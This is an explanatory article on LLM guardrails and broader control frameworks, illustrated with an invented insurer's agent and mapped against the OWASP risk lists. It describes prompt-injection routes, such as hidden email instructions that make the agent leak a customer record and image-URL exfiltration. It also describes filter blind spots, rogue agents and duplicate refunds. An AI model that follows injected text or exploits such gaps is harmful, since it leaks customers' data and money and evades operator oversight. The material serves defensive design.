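# LLM guardrails and broader AI guardrail frameworks: what each covers and what it leaves open

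## What counts as a guardrail

In artificial intelligence, a guardrail is a control meant to keep a system within limits its operator has set. The word became common with large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text to generate their own, and that now answer customers, write software and carry out tasks. Nobody can list in advance everything an LLM might write, so firms that deploy one add checks. In the narrow sense, a guardrail is one of these checks, a filter that passes or blocks the model's inputs or outputs. Broader senses also include access rights, server security, staff procedures and principles that governments publish. Buyers therefore learn little from hearing that a product "has guardrails" unless the seller explains which kinds it has.

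In an invented example, an insurer runs an assistant for its customers that handles 100,000 requests a month. Of these, 500 (one in 200) are harmful, such as attempts at fraud or at reading someone else's file. The assistant can search the insurer's policy documents, read the records of 400,000 customers, read and send email, and issue refunds of up to $200 each.

### The path of a request

A customer writes that her insurer charged her $140 June premium twice, and asks for the money back. Before calling the model, the software around it, which engineers call the harness, adds the insurer's standing system instructions (discuss only insurance, refund only duplicate payments) and descriptions of the tools the model may use to her message. It may also search the policy documents and add passages relevant to her question.

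The model cannot look up a payment itself. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own." It can only write a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and fills in the details, such as a payment lookup for customer 20417. The harness runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop in five steps, and one of its example tools issues refunds for lost orders. In the insurer's case, the first tool call returns two charges of $140, the second issues the refund, and on its third turn the model writes the customer a reply. This system is an agent, meaning one in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools.

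An input guardrail checks the customer's message before it reaches the model, and an output guardrail checks the model's reply before it reaches the customer. Each sits at an enforcement point, a place in the system where a control can inspect something and stop it. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the documentation of a widely known toolkit, lists five kinds of "rail": on inputs, retrieved documents, the course of the conversation, tool calls and outputs. Input and output rails are the most common.

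A guardrail's position affects what it can prevent. An output guardrail that checks the message telling a customer about her refund runs after the money has been sent. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns of a related gap in the company's kit for building agents. When several agents work in a chain, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the one that writes the final answer. The document advises developers to put the check next to the tool that creates the side effect.

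Text can also enter partway along the path. Suppose the assistant opens a stranger's email that contains, in white text on a white background, an order to forward the customer's file to an outside address. The harness adds the email to the same text that holds the insurer's instructions, and the model may treat the order as one of them. This is prompt injection, text that causes a model to follow instructions its operator did not intend. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) calls this variety indirect because the attacker is someone other than the user. An input guardrail that checks only the customer's message will miss the order in the email.

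### Three uses of the word

The narrow sense of "guardrail" goes back to 2023. In October, *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) presented an NVIDIA toolkit that acts as a proxy between user and model. Its rails could block harmful topics, but they could also hold a conversation to a set path or a particular style. The toolkit has since grown to the five kinds of rail that NVIDIA lists today. In December, Meta released a dedicated filter, described in *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023). The filter is a language model that takes a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe" with the category violated. Inan, Upasani and colleagues observed that existing moderation tools did not distinguish the risk in what a user asks from the risk in what a model answers, so they gave their model separate instructions for each. *Risk-certified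 prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) still uses the narrow sense, describing guardrails as filters that inspect inputs or outputs and decide whether to allow or block them.

A second use covers everything an organisation does to control its AI. IBM's *What are AI guardrails?* (Krantz and Jonker, 2025) lists four kinds. Data guardrails remove sensitive information and bias from the material that goes into a model; model guardrails include fine-tuning and monitoring; application guardrails block content and restrict what AI tools may do within a workflow; and infrastructure guardrails include access controls, encryption and logging. It also describes governance, the work of assigning responsibility and applying rules consistently, as a "zeroth" guardrail that underlies the other four. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) applies the term very broadly, to "technical,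 procedural, and ethical boundaries".

The third use comes from governments. Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard of 2024 consists of ten "guardrails" for organisations, such as keeping records and testing systems. The academic literature mixes this use with the others. *The Moral Check* (2026), for example, lists ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, in the same table of "ex-ante guardrails" as prompt filters and automatic cut-offs.

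The word "guardrail" is used for both published principles and software controls, but only the controls can stop an action such as a refund. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, separates four things that the word can cover: an objective, a technical control that serves it, a runtime guardrail (a control that intervenes while the system is working) and the evidence that the control ran. His example is an agent that buys supplies for a company. "Purchases above €5,000 need human approval" makes a good runtime guardrail, because software can check the amount before the order goes out and the rule needs no interpretation. "Supplier rankings should be fair, explainable and contestable" does not, so he leaves it to careful design, audits and human review. An organisation can therefore satisfy a governance framework while its deployed agent lacks meaningful runtime controls.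 That conclusion follows logically, though Koch has not tested his design method in a working deployment.

Even writers on AI security disagree about what counts as a guardrail. *What are LLM guardrails?*, from the cloud security company Wiz, extends the term to service accounts, data permissions and network isolation. *From Guardrails to Governance* (Parwani, 2026), on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, uses the term more narrowly. It says the scope of guardrails "ends at the boundary of language" and that an agent's actions need a separate control layer. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, falls between the two. It counts checks on tool calls as output guardrails but puts identity, access control and model hardening in separate classes. OpenAI's own usage varies too. Its documentation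 treats guardrails as automatic checks, separate from human approval, while its *A practical guide to building AI agents* also applies the word to an agent's written instructions.

| Who | Content in and out | Tool calls | Identity and access | Servers and networks | Training the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parwani | yes | no | no | no | not discussed |
| Kim and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no | no |
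| Wiz | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Krantz and Jonker | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes |

The companies' pages are evidence only of how the industry uses the word "guardrail." Wiz's page ends with a description of the company's products.

From here on, an **input/output guardrail** is a check on text, images or other content entering or leaving a model, which is the narrow sense of "LLM guardrail". This includes filters on retrieved passages and incoming emails, which also enter the model. A **broader guardrail framework** is a set of controls that also covers identity, data, infrastructure, agent actions and governance. A check on whether a refund may go ahead belongs to the framework, whatever its vendor calls it. **Coverage** is the share of possible inputs, outputs or actions that go through an enforcement point, whether or not the control there judges them correctly. If the insurer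 filters only customers' messages, it has complete coverage of those messages but none of the emails the assistant reads.

### Safety training and external controls

Neither definition includes safety training, which changes the model itself. A developer collects examples of good and bad answers, or has people rate the model's own answers, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it tends to refuse harmful requests. Rebedea and colleagues called the result "embedded" rails, in contrast to the "programmable" rails of their toolkit. An application's operator cannot easily change embedded rails once the model is running, but can quickly rewrite an external rule and apply it to another supplier's model.

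Training also happens before anyone knows where the model will be deployed. It may well make the insurer's model refuse to help forge a medical bill, but it cannot teach the model which of the 400,000 records this customer is entitled to see.

Filters add to the protection a model gets from its training. Rebedea and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo on the most harmful prompts from a public collection and an equal number of helpful ones. Relying on its training alone, the model blocked 93 per cent of the harmful prompts. Adding filters on both input and output raised this to nearly 99 per cent but also blocked 2 per cent of the helpful requests. The model is old and the prompts were fixed, with no attacker adapting to the filters, so these percentages are a poor guide to how a system in service today would perform. The team's advice against using its toolkit as the only safeguard has held up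 better.

Other writers define guardrails differently. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) contrasts alignment, which trains the model, with guardrails, which constrain it from outside, but then lists adversarial training as the innermost layer of guardrails. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) divide controls into "intrinsic" ones, which shape what a model is disposed to do, and "external" ones, which limit what it is able to do. They class learned filters as intrinsic, along with training. This grouping makes sense for someone who wants guarantees, because a learned filter can be fooled much as a trained model can. It is less useful to an operator deciding what to install, because the operator can add or replace a filter without changing the model.

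System instructions don't fit well in either category. They don't change the model's weights, but they also can't block anything by themselves. An instruction never to refund more than $200 works only as long as the model follows it.

### Probabilistic and deterministic controls

Microsoft's 2025 article names the distinction Hyland-Wood and colleagues sought between controls that usually work and controls that always do. A probabilistic defence reduces the likelihood of an attack but may miss some instances. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail, even when the system contains a language model whose behaviour nobody can predict exactly.

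Microsoft's example of the first is Prompt Shields, a classifier that the company trained on known injection techniques in several languages. Placed in front of the insurer's model, it would estimate whether the stranger's email contains an attack. It might miss an attack with new wording, or block a harmless email. Microsoft's guidance for system designers, *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, lists such false alarms among the drawbacks of probabilistic defences.

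The deterministic example concerns data theft through images. Hidden text directs the model to include an image in its reply. The image's address points to the attacker's server and contains the user's private data, so the user's browser sends the data to the attacker when it loads the image, without a click. After an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, reported a flaw of this sort, Microsoft blocked this route, so it stays closed however an attacker words the hidden text. The guarantee covers only this route, and an assistant that can send email could still leak data by email.

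A mathematical result explains why some policies admit a guarantee and others do not. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) define a policy as a set of forbidden outputs and call a guard exact if it blocks all of them and passes everything else. They prove that, for a model able to produce any finite string of text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always settle whether a given string is forbidden. If the policy is decidable, the guard can simply run that algorithm. Conversely, anyone with an exact guard can decide whether a string is forbidden by searching through prompts and random choices until the model produces it, then checking whether the guard blocks it. The search always ends because the model can produce any string. An undecidable policy therefore has no exact guard, and every guard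 for it errs on infinitely many strings. Policies that forbid code according to what it would do when run are, in full generality, undecidable.

This result is weaker than it sounds because it sets no minimum for a filter's average error rate, and exact enforcement remains possible in principle when outputs have a maximum length, as a real model's replies do. Its practical use is to show how filtering text differs from controlling actions. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor that sees every action of a running program, and can stop each one, can exactly enforce a policy that names the forbidden actions. For example, payment software can enforce "Never pay a refund above $200" with one comparison that no prompt can change, while any filter enforcing "Never write anything that helps a fraudster" has to rely on judgement.

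A rule can be enforced exactly and still be a poor rule: thirty fraudulent refunds of $150 each fall within the insurer's limit but cost it $4,500. The distinction between deterministic and probabilistic guardrails also doesn't match the one between filters and the rest of a framework. A list of permitted web addresses, which Kim and colleagues class as an input guardrail, is deterministic, while a second model that checks tool calls for suspicious refunds is probabilistic.

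## Listing what can go wrong in one system

It is better to begin by asking who can use the system, what it reads, what it can do and whom it could harm, because a firm that buys a filter first tends to worry about the failures the filter can catch. The answers depend heavily on what surrounds the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a claims assistant as its running example. It says "the difference is not in the model" between an assistant that answers questions and one that can also update a claim or trigger a payment, and it treats the two as different systems.

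### Four questions about the insurer's assistant

Customers use the insurer's assistant, and so do the employees who take over difficult cases and look up records through it. Anyone who knows the insurer's email address can also get text to the model. Kim and colleagues similarly sort attackers by position. An external attacker can only plant material that the agent may later retrieve, a user-level attacker can type into the agent, and an internal attacker has gained access to a component such as the model or its memory. They consider the external attacker the most constrained of the three, but highly realistic.

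The insurer's assistant reads policy documents, customer records and all incoming email, including attachments. It can also send email and pay refunds. Kim and colleagues rate designs like this on seven dimensions: trust in inputs, sensitivity of the data, workflow, actions, memory, tools and user interface. Risk generally rises with flexibility on each. The assistant is at the most flexible end on inputs (a stranger may have written the email), workflow (the model chooses its own steps) and actions (it changes things outside itself). It is in the middle on tools because the insurer has given it a fixed set.

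Untrusted inputs, memory and outside tools give an attacker more ways in, while access to sensitive data and the ability to act largely determine how much damage follows. If the insurer removed the assistant's ability to send email, an attachment with hidden instructions would be just as likely to arrive, but it could no longer make the assistant email out a record.

Many of the people at risk never use the assistant. It can read the records of 400,000 people but received only 100,000 requests in the month, so at least 300,000 of those people did not use it that month. Others at risk, such as the recipient of an email it sends, may not be customers.

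### Ten failures

The following ten failures serve as test cases for the controls discussed below.

1. A customer asks the assistant to write a threatening letter to a witness in his accident claim.
2. The assistant misstates a refund rule, telling a customer that she has 60 days to ask when the policy allows 30.
3. An email attachment carries hidden instructions, and the assistant sends another customer's record to an outside address.
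4. A customer asks for someone else's record, such as her former husband's.
5. An employee pastes a confidential claims file into an outside chatbot that the insurer does not run.
6. A thief steals a token, a string of characters that software accepts as proof of identity, and uses it from another computer to read records.
7. The assistant refunds the same payment several times, each time through a valid tool call for less than $200.
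8. An attacker has altered a software package that the harness depends on, and the package reads the passwords and keys stored on the server.
9. A script on the server connects to the internet directly, without passing the gateway that checks the assistant's tool calls.
10. An employee finds that customers' data has leaked, but nobody reports the breach.

Only some of these problems, such as the threatening letter and the request for a former husband's record, come from the insurer's 500 harmful requests a month. The misstated rule and the duplicate refunds can arise from the other 99,500 requests, which are harmless. If the assistant misstated a rule in one in every thousand of those, about 100 customers a month would receive wrong information. The employee's outside chatbot and the unreported breach don't involve a request to the assistant.

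### The two OWASP lists

A firm can check its own list against published ones. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, keeps two that apply to the insurer. The first (OWASP, 2026), released on 3 August, ranks ten risks in applications built on LLMs. The second (OWASP, 2025), released in December and still the latest edition, names ten risks in agents.

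Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells testing software, explains how OWASP divides risks between two lists. The LLM list covers a model that is one component of an application. The agentic list applies once the model can call tools, keep memory between sessions and cause effects elsewhere. The insurer's assistant answers questions and also sends money, so the insurer needs both lists. The lists overlap because attackers often use prompt injection to hijack an agent's goal, so the twenty entries describe fewer than twenty separate risks.

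Respan suggests naming the system feature that makes each entry reachable. For the insurer, the refund tool makes Excessive Agency reachable, and the document search makes retrieval weaknesses reachable. If an entry has no feature beside it, either the entry is irrelevant or the firm has forgotten part of its system. A vendor's claim to cover "LLM06" is of little use to a buyer without a year, because the label meant Excessive Agency in the 2025 list and means Unbounded Consumption in the 2026 one.

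The order of the LLM list is weak evidence of what will happen to any one firm. For the 2026 edition, OWASP based three-quarters of the ranking on practitioners' votes and one quarter on a record of incidents. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, by the project's two leads (Lambros and Wilson, 2026), compares the expert ranking with one derived from 6,639 incidents. Agreement was about 0.20 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and the 90 per cent interval included zero.

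If the ranking had used only incident counts, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten, and misinformation, which voters put near the bottom, would have been near the top. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that security teams fight injection hard, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it, because there would also be few incidents if injection were simply rare. The high count for misinformation gives the insurer a reason to take the misstated refund rule more seriously than the voters would have.

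### What a filter can see

Suppose the insurer's filter checks everything that enters or leaves the model, including retrieved passages, emails and the wording of tool calls, but has no information about access rights, payment histories or server activity. Many real filters check less. A failure is visible to the filter if it shows in that content. It is partly visible if only some of its forms show, or if the content reveals only part of what makes it harmful. It is not visible if the content would look the same without the failure. The table applies this test to both lists. "ASI" is OWASP's prefix for the agentic entries.

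| Entry | Seen? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt injection | yes | The instructions enter as content the model reads |
| LLM02 Sensitive information disclosure | partly | Replies pass the filter; server logs and response times do not |
| LLM03 Excessive agency | no | The fault is in the permissions |
| LLM04 Supply chain | no | The tampering is in models and software |
| LLM05 Data and model poisoning | partly | A poisoned document passes the filter; a change to the model's weights does not |
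| LLM06 Unbounded consumption | partly | One huge message shows; the monthly bill does not |
| LLM07 Misinformation | partly | The false sentence shows, but not always the fact that refutes it |
| LLM08 Hidden context exposure | partly | Copied system instructions show; ones a user infers from many replies do not |
| LLM09 Vector and embedding weaknesses | no | The fault is in how the search stores and selects passages |
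| LLM10 Improper output handling | yes | The dangerous code or link leaves the model as output |
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | yes | The text that redirects the agent enters the model |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | partly | A manipulated tool result shows; harm from a series of valid calls may not |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | no | Text does not show who holds which rights |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | partly | A poisoned tool description shows; altered code does not |
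| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | partly | Code the model writes shows; what it will do when run may not |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | partly | Planted instructions show; a planted falsehood looks like any other memory |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | no | A forged message can read exactly like a real one |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | no | The fault spreads between systems through steps that each look ordinary |
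| ASI09 Human–agent trust exploitation | partly | The persuasive explanation shows; what it conceals may not |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | no | The drift is in conduct over time |

A filter can fully detect two of the ten entries on the LLM list, partly detect five and cannot detect three. On the agentic list, it can fully detect one, partly detect five and cannot detect four. Across both lists, it can detect three of the twenty entries fully, ten partly and seven not at all. The small difference between the lists is consistent with Microsoft's observation, in its guide to the agentic list, that agentic failures are rarely "bad output".

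A "yes" in the table means the evidence reaches the filter, but the filter may still misjudge it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP advises developers to assume that an injection will eventually succeed and to limit what the model may then do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise pairs prompt injection with review before any consequential action, as well as with input and output checks.

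The "no" for Excessive Agency is the most disputable, because a filter does read the email or refund request that does the damage. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which presents a guard model for agents, counts the entry as covered. But the entry concerns power the model should not have had, or what it "has been handed", as Constantin (2026) puts it in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*. An assistant that only needs to read a mailbox but can also send from it has too much power even before anyone writes anything. If it then sends a polite email to the wrong person, its text looks no different from any other polite email's.

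The filter can help with Improper Output Handling, even though the flaw is in the program that receives the output. A reply containing a script that would run in the customer's browser looks different from a safe reply, so the filter can remove the script. The filter is less useful for a $140 refund request, because the text can look the same whether or not the payment is due.

The two supply chain entries get different verdicts because an agent reads descriptions of its tools. Kim and colleagues point out that an attacker can hide instructions in a tool's name or description, or put malicious code in the tool itself. The filter can read only the description. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of coding agents, also lists content filtering as a relevant control for the agentic entry.

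Many systems find relevant passages by converting text into lists of numbers, called vectors or embeddings, and looking for lists that are close together. One weakness of this method is that if customers' letters share one store, a search can return the wrong customer's letter. The filter will read that letter, but the text may not show that the search should not have had access to it. The filter can miss forged messages between agents for the same reason, since the text may look normal even when the message comes from the wrong sender.

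Unbounded Consumption is rated "partly" because OWASP's recommended controls include a limit on input size, which is a check on what enters the model. The rating could reasonably drop to "no", since Kim and colleagues' table of defences lists neither input nor output guardrails against resource draining. Misinformation could be rated higher in the insurer's case, because a filter can compare the reply with the policy passage that contains the 30-day rule, but only if the harness has retrieved that passage.

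*SingGuard-NSFA* provides a rough check on the count. It lists eight of the ten entries in the 2025 LLM list and six of the ten agentic ones as covered, meaning that its classification of risks has a place for them. The table marks seven and six as "yes" or "partly". Unlike the table, *SingGuard-NSFA* includes Excessive Agency, vector weaknesses and identity abuse, and leaves out misinformation and the agentic supply chain. The count also depends on how guardrails are defined. Kim and colleagues use the term more broadly, so that output guardrails include rules on tool calls and on messages between agents. Under that definition, Excessive Agency and Insecure Inter-Agent Communication would move to "partly", leaving five entries that a filter could not detect.

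### What the lists leave out

Some of the insurer's ten failures do not clearly fit either list. A plain request for a threatening letter needs no injected instruction and exploits no software flaw. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises both lists for limited coverage of harmful content and minimal coverage of a system's life cycle. Cisco was presenting its own framework as an alternative, and the criticism predates the 2026 LLM edition, but the threatening letter supports the point about harmful content. The unreported breach is missing because the lists cover risks in applications, whereas the failure to report was by the people running one. The employee's use of an outside chatbot is closest to Sensitive Information Disclosure, which includes data that users accidentally enter into a model and that later appears in its replies. However, the insurer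 does not operate that chatbot and cannot put a filter inside it.

Academic research has a similar gap. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025. About 66 per cent dealt with attacks on a model's inputs, such as prompt injection, while four papers (4.7 per cent) dealt with actions, such as the misuse of tools. One reviewer classified most of the papers, though a second agreed closely on a sample of 15. A firm that based its list of failures on this literature would probably pay much more attention to the hidden instructions in an attachment than to duplicate refunds.

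Both lists also barely cover harm by a user whose access is legitimate. Suppose an employee of the insurer is allowed to open any customer's file because her work requires it. She asks the assistant for the addresses of customers who have insured jewellery and sells them to a burglar. She has not injected anything or stolen a token. Microsoft's summary of Identity and Privilege Abuse refers to gaining "unauthorized access or actions", but the insurer authorised her to open these files. Kim and colleagues' user-level attacker feeds malicious content to the agent, which she doesn't need to do. A colleague checking whether those customers have enough cover could make the same request, word for word. To catch her, the insurer would have to notice that she had opened hundreds of files unconnected with any case assigned to her.

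## Setting filters on the model's inputs and outputs

Two of the insurer's ten failures, the threatening letter and the misstated refund rule, are fully visible in the assistant's inputs and outputs, but they need different filters. Anyone who reads the letter can see that it is harmful, but finding the error in "You have 60 days to ask for a refund" requires checking the policy.

A firm can rent its filters or run its own. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out language models through its Bedrock service and sells filters alongside them under the name Guardrails. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six types: content filters, denied topics, word filters, sensitive information filters, contextual grounding checks and Automated Reasoning checks. A firm can attach them to its model calls or submit any text to them without calling a model. The main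 alternative is a guard model, a language model trained to judge text, which a firm can download and run on its own machines.

### How each type of filter decides

The simplest filter compares text with a list. Bedrock's word filters block exact matches, such as swear words or the names of competitors. A regular expression matches patterns instead, so a rule for "five digits in a row" would find customer number 20417 in a reply, but it would also find every American ZIP code. Lists and patterns are fast and give the same result every time, which suits anything with a fixed form. They do little against threats, because a threat like "It would be a shame if you testified" can consist entirely of ordinary words.

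A trained classifier can catch an unsafe sentence if it has learned from enough similar ones. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the usual method. Developers label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a policy, then train the classifier on those labels. The classifier isn't given the policy, so it has to infer it from the examples. It runs quickly and takes little compute, but developers have to retrain it when the policy changes. Bedrock's content filters cover six predefined categories: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. For anything else, operators can describe a "denied topic", such as illegal investment advice in a bank's chatbot. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard, a downloadable model that sorts both prompts and responses into categories and adds a level of risk (Qwen, 2025).

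Some newer guard models take a written policy as input, along with the text to be checked. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, returns a decision with the reasoning behind it. The operator can reword the policy and apply the new version to the next message. OpenAI recommends this for harms that are new or changing, and for firms with too few examples to train a classifier. It also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning is slow and takes a lot of computing. In some of OpenAI's own launches, safety reasoning took up to 16 per cent of all the computing. To reduce this, the company uses a small, fast classifier to pick out texts on sensitive subjects and sends only those to the slower model. The small classifier has to err on the side of picking out too much, because any text it misses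 never reaches the slower model.

Shieldstral, a smaller model described in Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, dispenses with the written reasoning. The operator supplies some context, one yes-or-no question ("Does this content promote physical violence?") and the text or image to judge. Before it writes a word, a language model computes a raw score for each word it might write next. Shieldstral uses only the scores for "yes" and "no", here $y$ and $n$, and converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

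$$s = \frac{e^{y}}{e^{y} + e^{n}}$$

Equal scores give 0.5, and a score 2 higher for "yes" gives about 0.88. The operator decides how high $s$ must be before the filter acts. Shieldstral needs only one graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, but it answers one question at a time. If the insurer checked every customer's message and every reply against eight rules, it would run the model 1.6 million times a month. It could merge the rules into one question to avoid this, but then it wouldn't know which rule a text had broken. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) presents a model that answers many policy questions in a single pass with a roughly constant amount of computation, which would cut the number of runs to 200,000 a month.

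| Open guard model | Released | Rules it applies | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | Built-in categories | Verdict without explanation |
| Qwen3Guard | September 2025 | Built-in categories | Category and level of risk |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | October 2025 | The operator's written policy | Decision with reasoning |
| SingGuard | June 2026 | Built-in list, which the operator can narrow, widen or replace | Verdict under the rules in force |
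| Shieldstral | August 2026 | The operator's question | Score from 0 to 1 |
| CoPE-B-S1 | October 2026 | Several criteria from the operator | Several decisions at once |

Guard models are moving towards rules that the operator writes, but unevenly. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that compares guard models, marks all five Llama Guard versions it covers as lacking user-defined categories. It lists two model families from 2026 differently, with YuFeng-XGuard accepting such categories and Octopus not. These labels are rough, since even the first Llama Guard took its list of categories as part of its input, so operators could change it. *SingGuard* (2026) has a default list of harms that the operator can change while the filter is running.

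Personal-data filters look for types of information: Bedrock's estimates whether a stretch of text is, for example, a date of birth, an address or a Social Security number, and the operator can add its own patterns. According to AWS, the filter can then reject the whole text or mask each item by replacing it with a tag. Masking suits the call centre in one of AWS's examples, which wants conversation summaries without customers' names. It suits the insurer's incoming messages less well, because an assistant that sees a tag instead of a customer number cannot look up that customer's payments. The filter also doesn't identify whose data it has found, so it treats a customer's own address and her former husband's the same way.

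A grounding check compares an answer with a source. The filter described in AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* takes a reference text, the user's question and the model's answer. It returns one score for whether the answer follows from the reference text and another for whether it addresses the question. In one of AWS's examples, a bank's list of fees includes a 23.99 per cent charge for late credit card payments. An answer giving 23.99 per cent as the card's *transaction* charge is relevant but ungrounded, because it attaches a real number to the wrong fee. The insurer's 60-day error is much the same.

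Bedrock offers this check in two versions, and the default, Classic, suits a chat assistant poorly. It lowers the score for anything absent from the source, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases, and AWS does not support it for conversation. The Standard version has neither limitation, but a firm that chooses it must specify it again whenever it updates the check's settings, or Bedrock switches back to Classic. Both versions limit the question to 1,000 characters, so the insurer's harness would have to extract the question from a long email before running the check.

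Formal rule checks compare the model's answers with a policy expressed as logical rules. The operator uploads a policy document, and a language model extracts rules and variables from it, as AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains. The operator then reviews the rules and tests them on sample questions. When the assistant writes an answer, a language model translates it into values for the variables, and the software checks whether those values are consistent with the rules. AWS recommends the method for matters such as insurance eligibility, where several conditions interact.

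The proof covers the logic but not the translation, which a language model does and can get wrong. It also covers only what the policy's variables describe. AWS gives the example of a student who says he may hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine, the check may mark his statement as valid.

### Threshold, timing and response

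Most of these filters produce a score or a level, and the operator sets the threshold for acting on it. A stricter threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes settings based on the filter's confidence that a text is harmful. "Low" strength blocks only text classified as harmful with high confidence, "medium" also blocks text classified with medium confidence, and "high" extends this to low confidence.

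Microsoft's Foundry, a rival platform for building AI applications, uses the same words for the minimum severity at which it flags content. "Low" flags everything of low severity and above, while "high" flags only high-severity content. An engineer who moves from Bedrock to Foundry and keeps the setting at "high" would go from the strictest filter to the loosest. Microsoft's documentation labels "low" as least restrictive and "high" as most restrictive, which contradicts the behaviour it describes in the same table. Testing the filter with a few messages is a better guide than the labels.

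Whether a filter blocks by confidence or by severity affects what gets through. A plain but mild insult may score high on confidence and low on severity. A veiled threat to a witness may score low on confidence because the words are ambiguous, but high on severity because the harm is serious if the threat is real.

The second setting is when the filter runs. In OpenAI's agent kit, an input check can run before the main model starts (blocking) or alongside it (parallel). Suppose a filter takes 2 seconds and the insurer's model takes 0.8 seconds to write its first tool call. If they run in parallel, the harness could pay a refund 1.2 seconds before the filter flags the request. OpenAI advises blocking where starting the agent is costly or risky, which applies to any agent that can send money or email.

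Developers face a similar choice with replies if their software displays them as the model writes. By default, Bedrock holds back each chunk of text until its filters have scanned it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* also describes an asynchronous mode, which sends each chunk immediately and cuts the reply off if the filter finds a problem. By then, the customer may have read the offending part. Bedrock cannot mask personal data in this mode, and Automated Reasoning checks need the complete reply in either mode.

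The third setting is what the filter does when it detects something. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three options: block the text, mask part of it, or "detect", which records the finding and lets the text through. Detecting is useful for a trial because the operator can see what a stricter setting would have blocked before applying it to customers. Foundry's equivalent of "detect" is "annotate", which is available only for models, so a filter on a Foundry agent has to block.

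A harness can also ask the model for another attempt, pass the case to a person, or switch to a different model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. A user whose innocent question triggers the filter still gets an answer, and the weaker model is less able to help with something dangerous. Switching to a weaker model would not help the insurer with the threatening letter, since a weak model can write one too. The insurer could instead send doubtful requests to a copy of its assistant that has no email or refund tools.

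### Text that never reaches a filter

Even a well-chosen, sensibly configured filter may cover less than its operator thinks. Bedrock's filters do not examine reasoning blocks, the working notes some models write before answering. If the insurer's harness stored those notes in a log or showed them to employees, any personal data in them would appear there unfiltered.

The operator can also narrow the coverage by accident. Bedrock lets a harness tag the part of a prompt that the filters should check, and they skip the rest. That saves time on the insurer's own instructions, but it is dangerous if the untagged part includes an email from a stranger. The grounding check can create a less obvious gap. When a harness marks a text as the reference source, Bedrock's other filters skip that text unless the harness marks it for them too. An engineer who wanted to check the assistant's summary of an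 email might mark the email as the source, and so turn off prompt-attack detection for the text most likely to contain an attack.

Splitting an assistant into several agents leaves gaps in its input and output checks. Suppose the insurer has one agent that sorts messages, a second that reads emails and records, and a third that issues refunds and writes replies. OpenAI's kit applies input checks only to the first agent and output checks only to the last, so the second would have neither. Attaching checks to the second agent's tools would close the gap only for those tools.

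In Foundry, adding a guardrail to an agent can remove protection. An agent without its own guardrail inherits the one on its model, but a guardrail assigned to the agent replaces the model's completely. If an engineer creates an agent guardrail to check tool calls and forgets to copy over the model's detection of indirect attacks, the agent loses that detection. Some controls, including the groundedness check the insurer would want for its refund rule, have no effect on agents even when the operator includes them.

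Microsoft lets a company require minimum filters on all its model deployments and lists those that fall short, though administrators can grant exceptions. Microsoft describes the requirement as applying to model deployments, and an agent's guardrail overrides its model's. A report showing that a model complies therefore does not establish that an agent using it has the same filters.

A company can also include a safeguard in one product but not in another. OpenAI warns that Auto-review, a safeguard in its coding agent Codex, does not automatically carry over to applications built on its interface or its agent kit, so developers have to add review to their own harness. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) lists directing people to accurate voting information among the company's election safeguards. A firm that built its own voting assistant on Anthropic's model, Claude,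 would need to test whether the assistant did the same.

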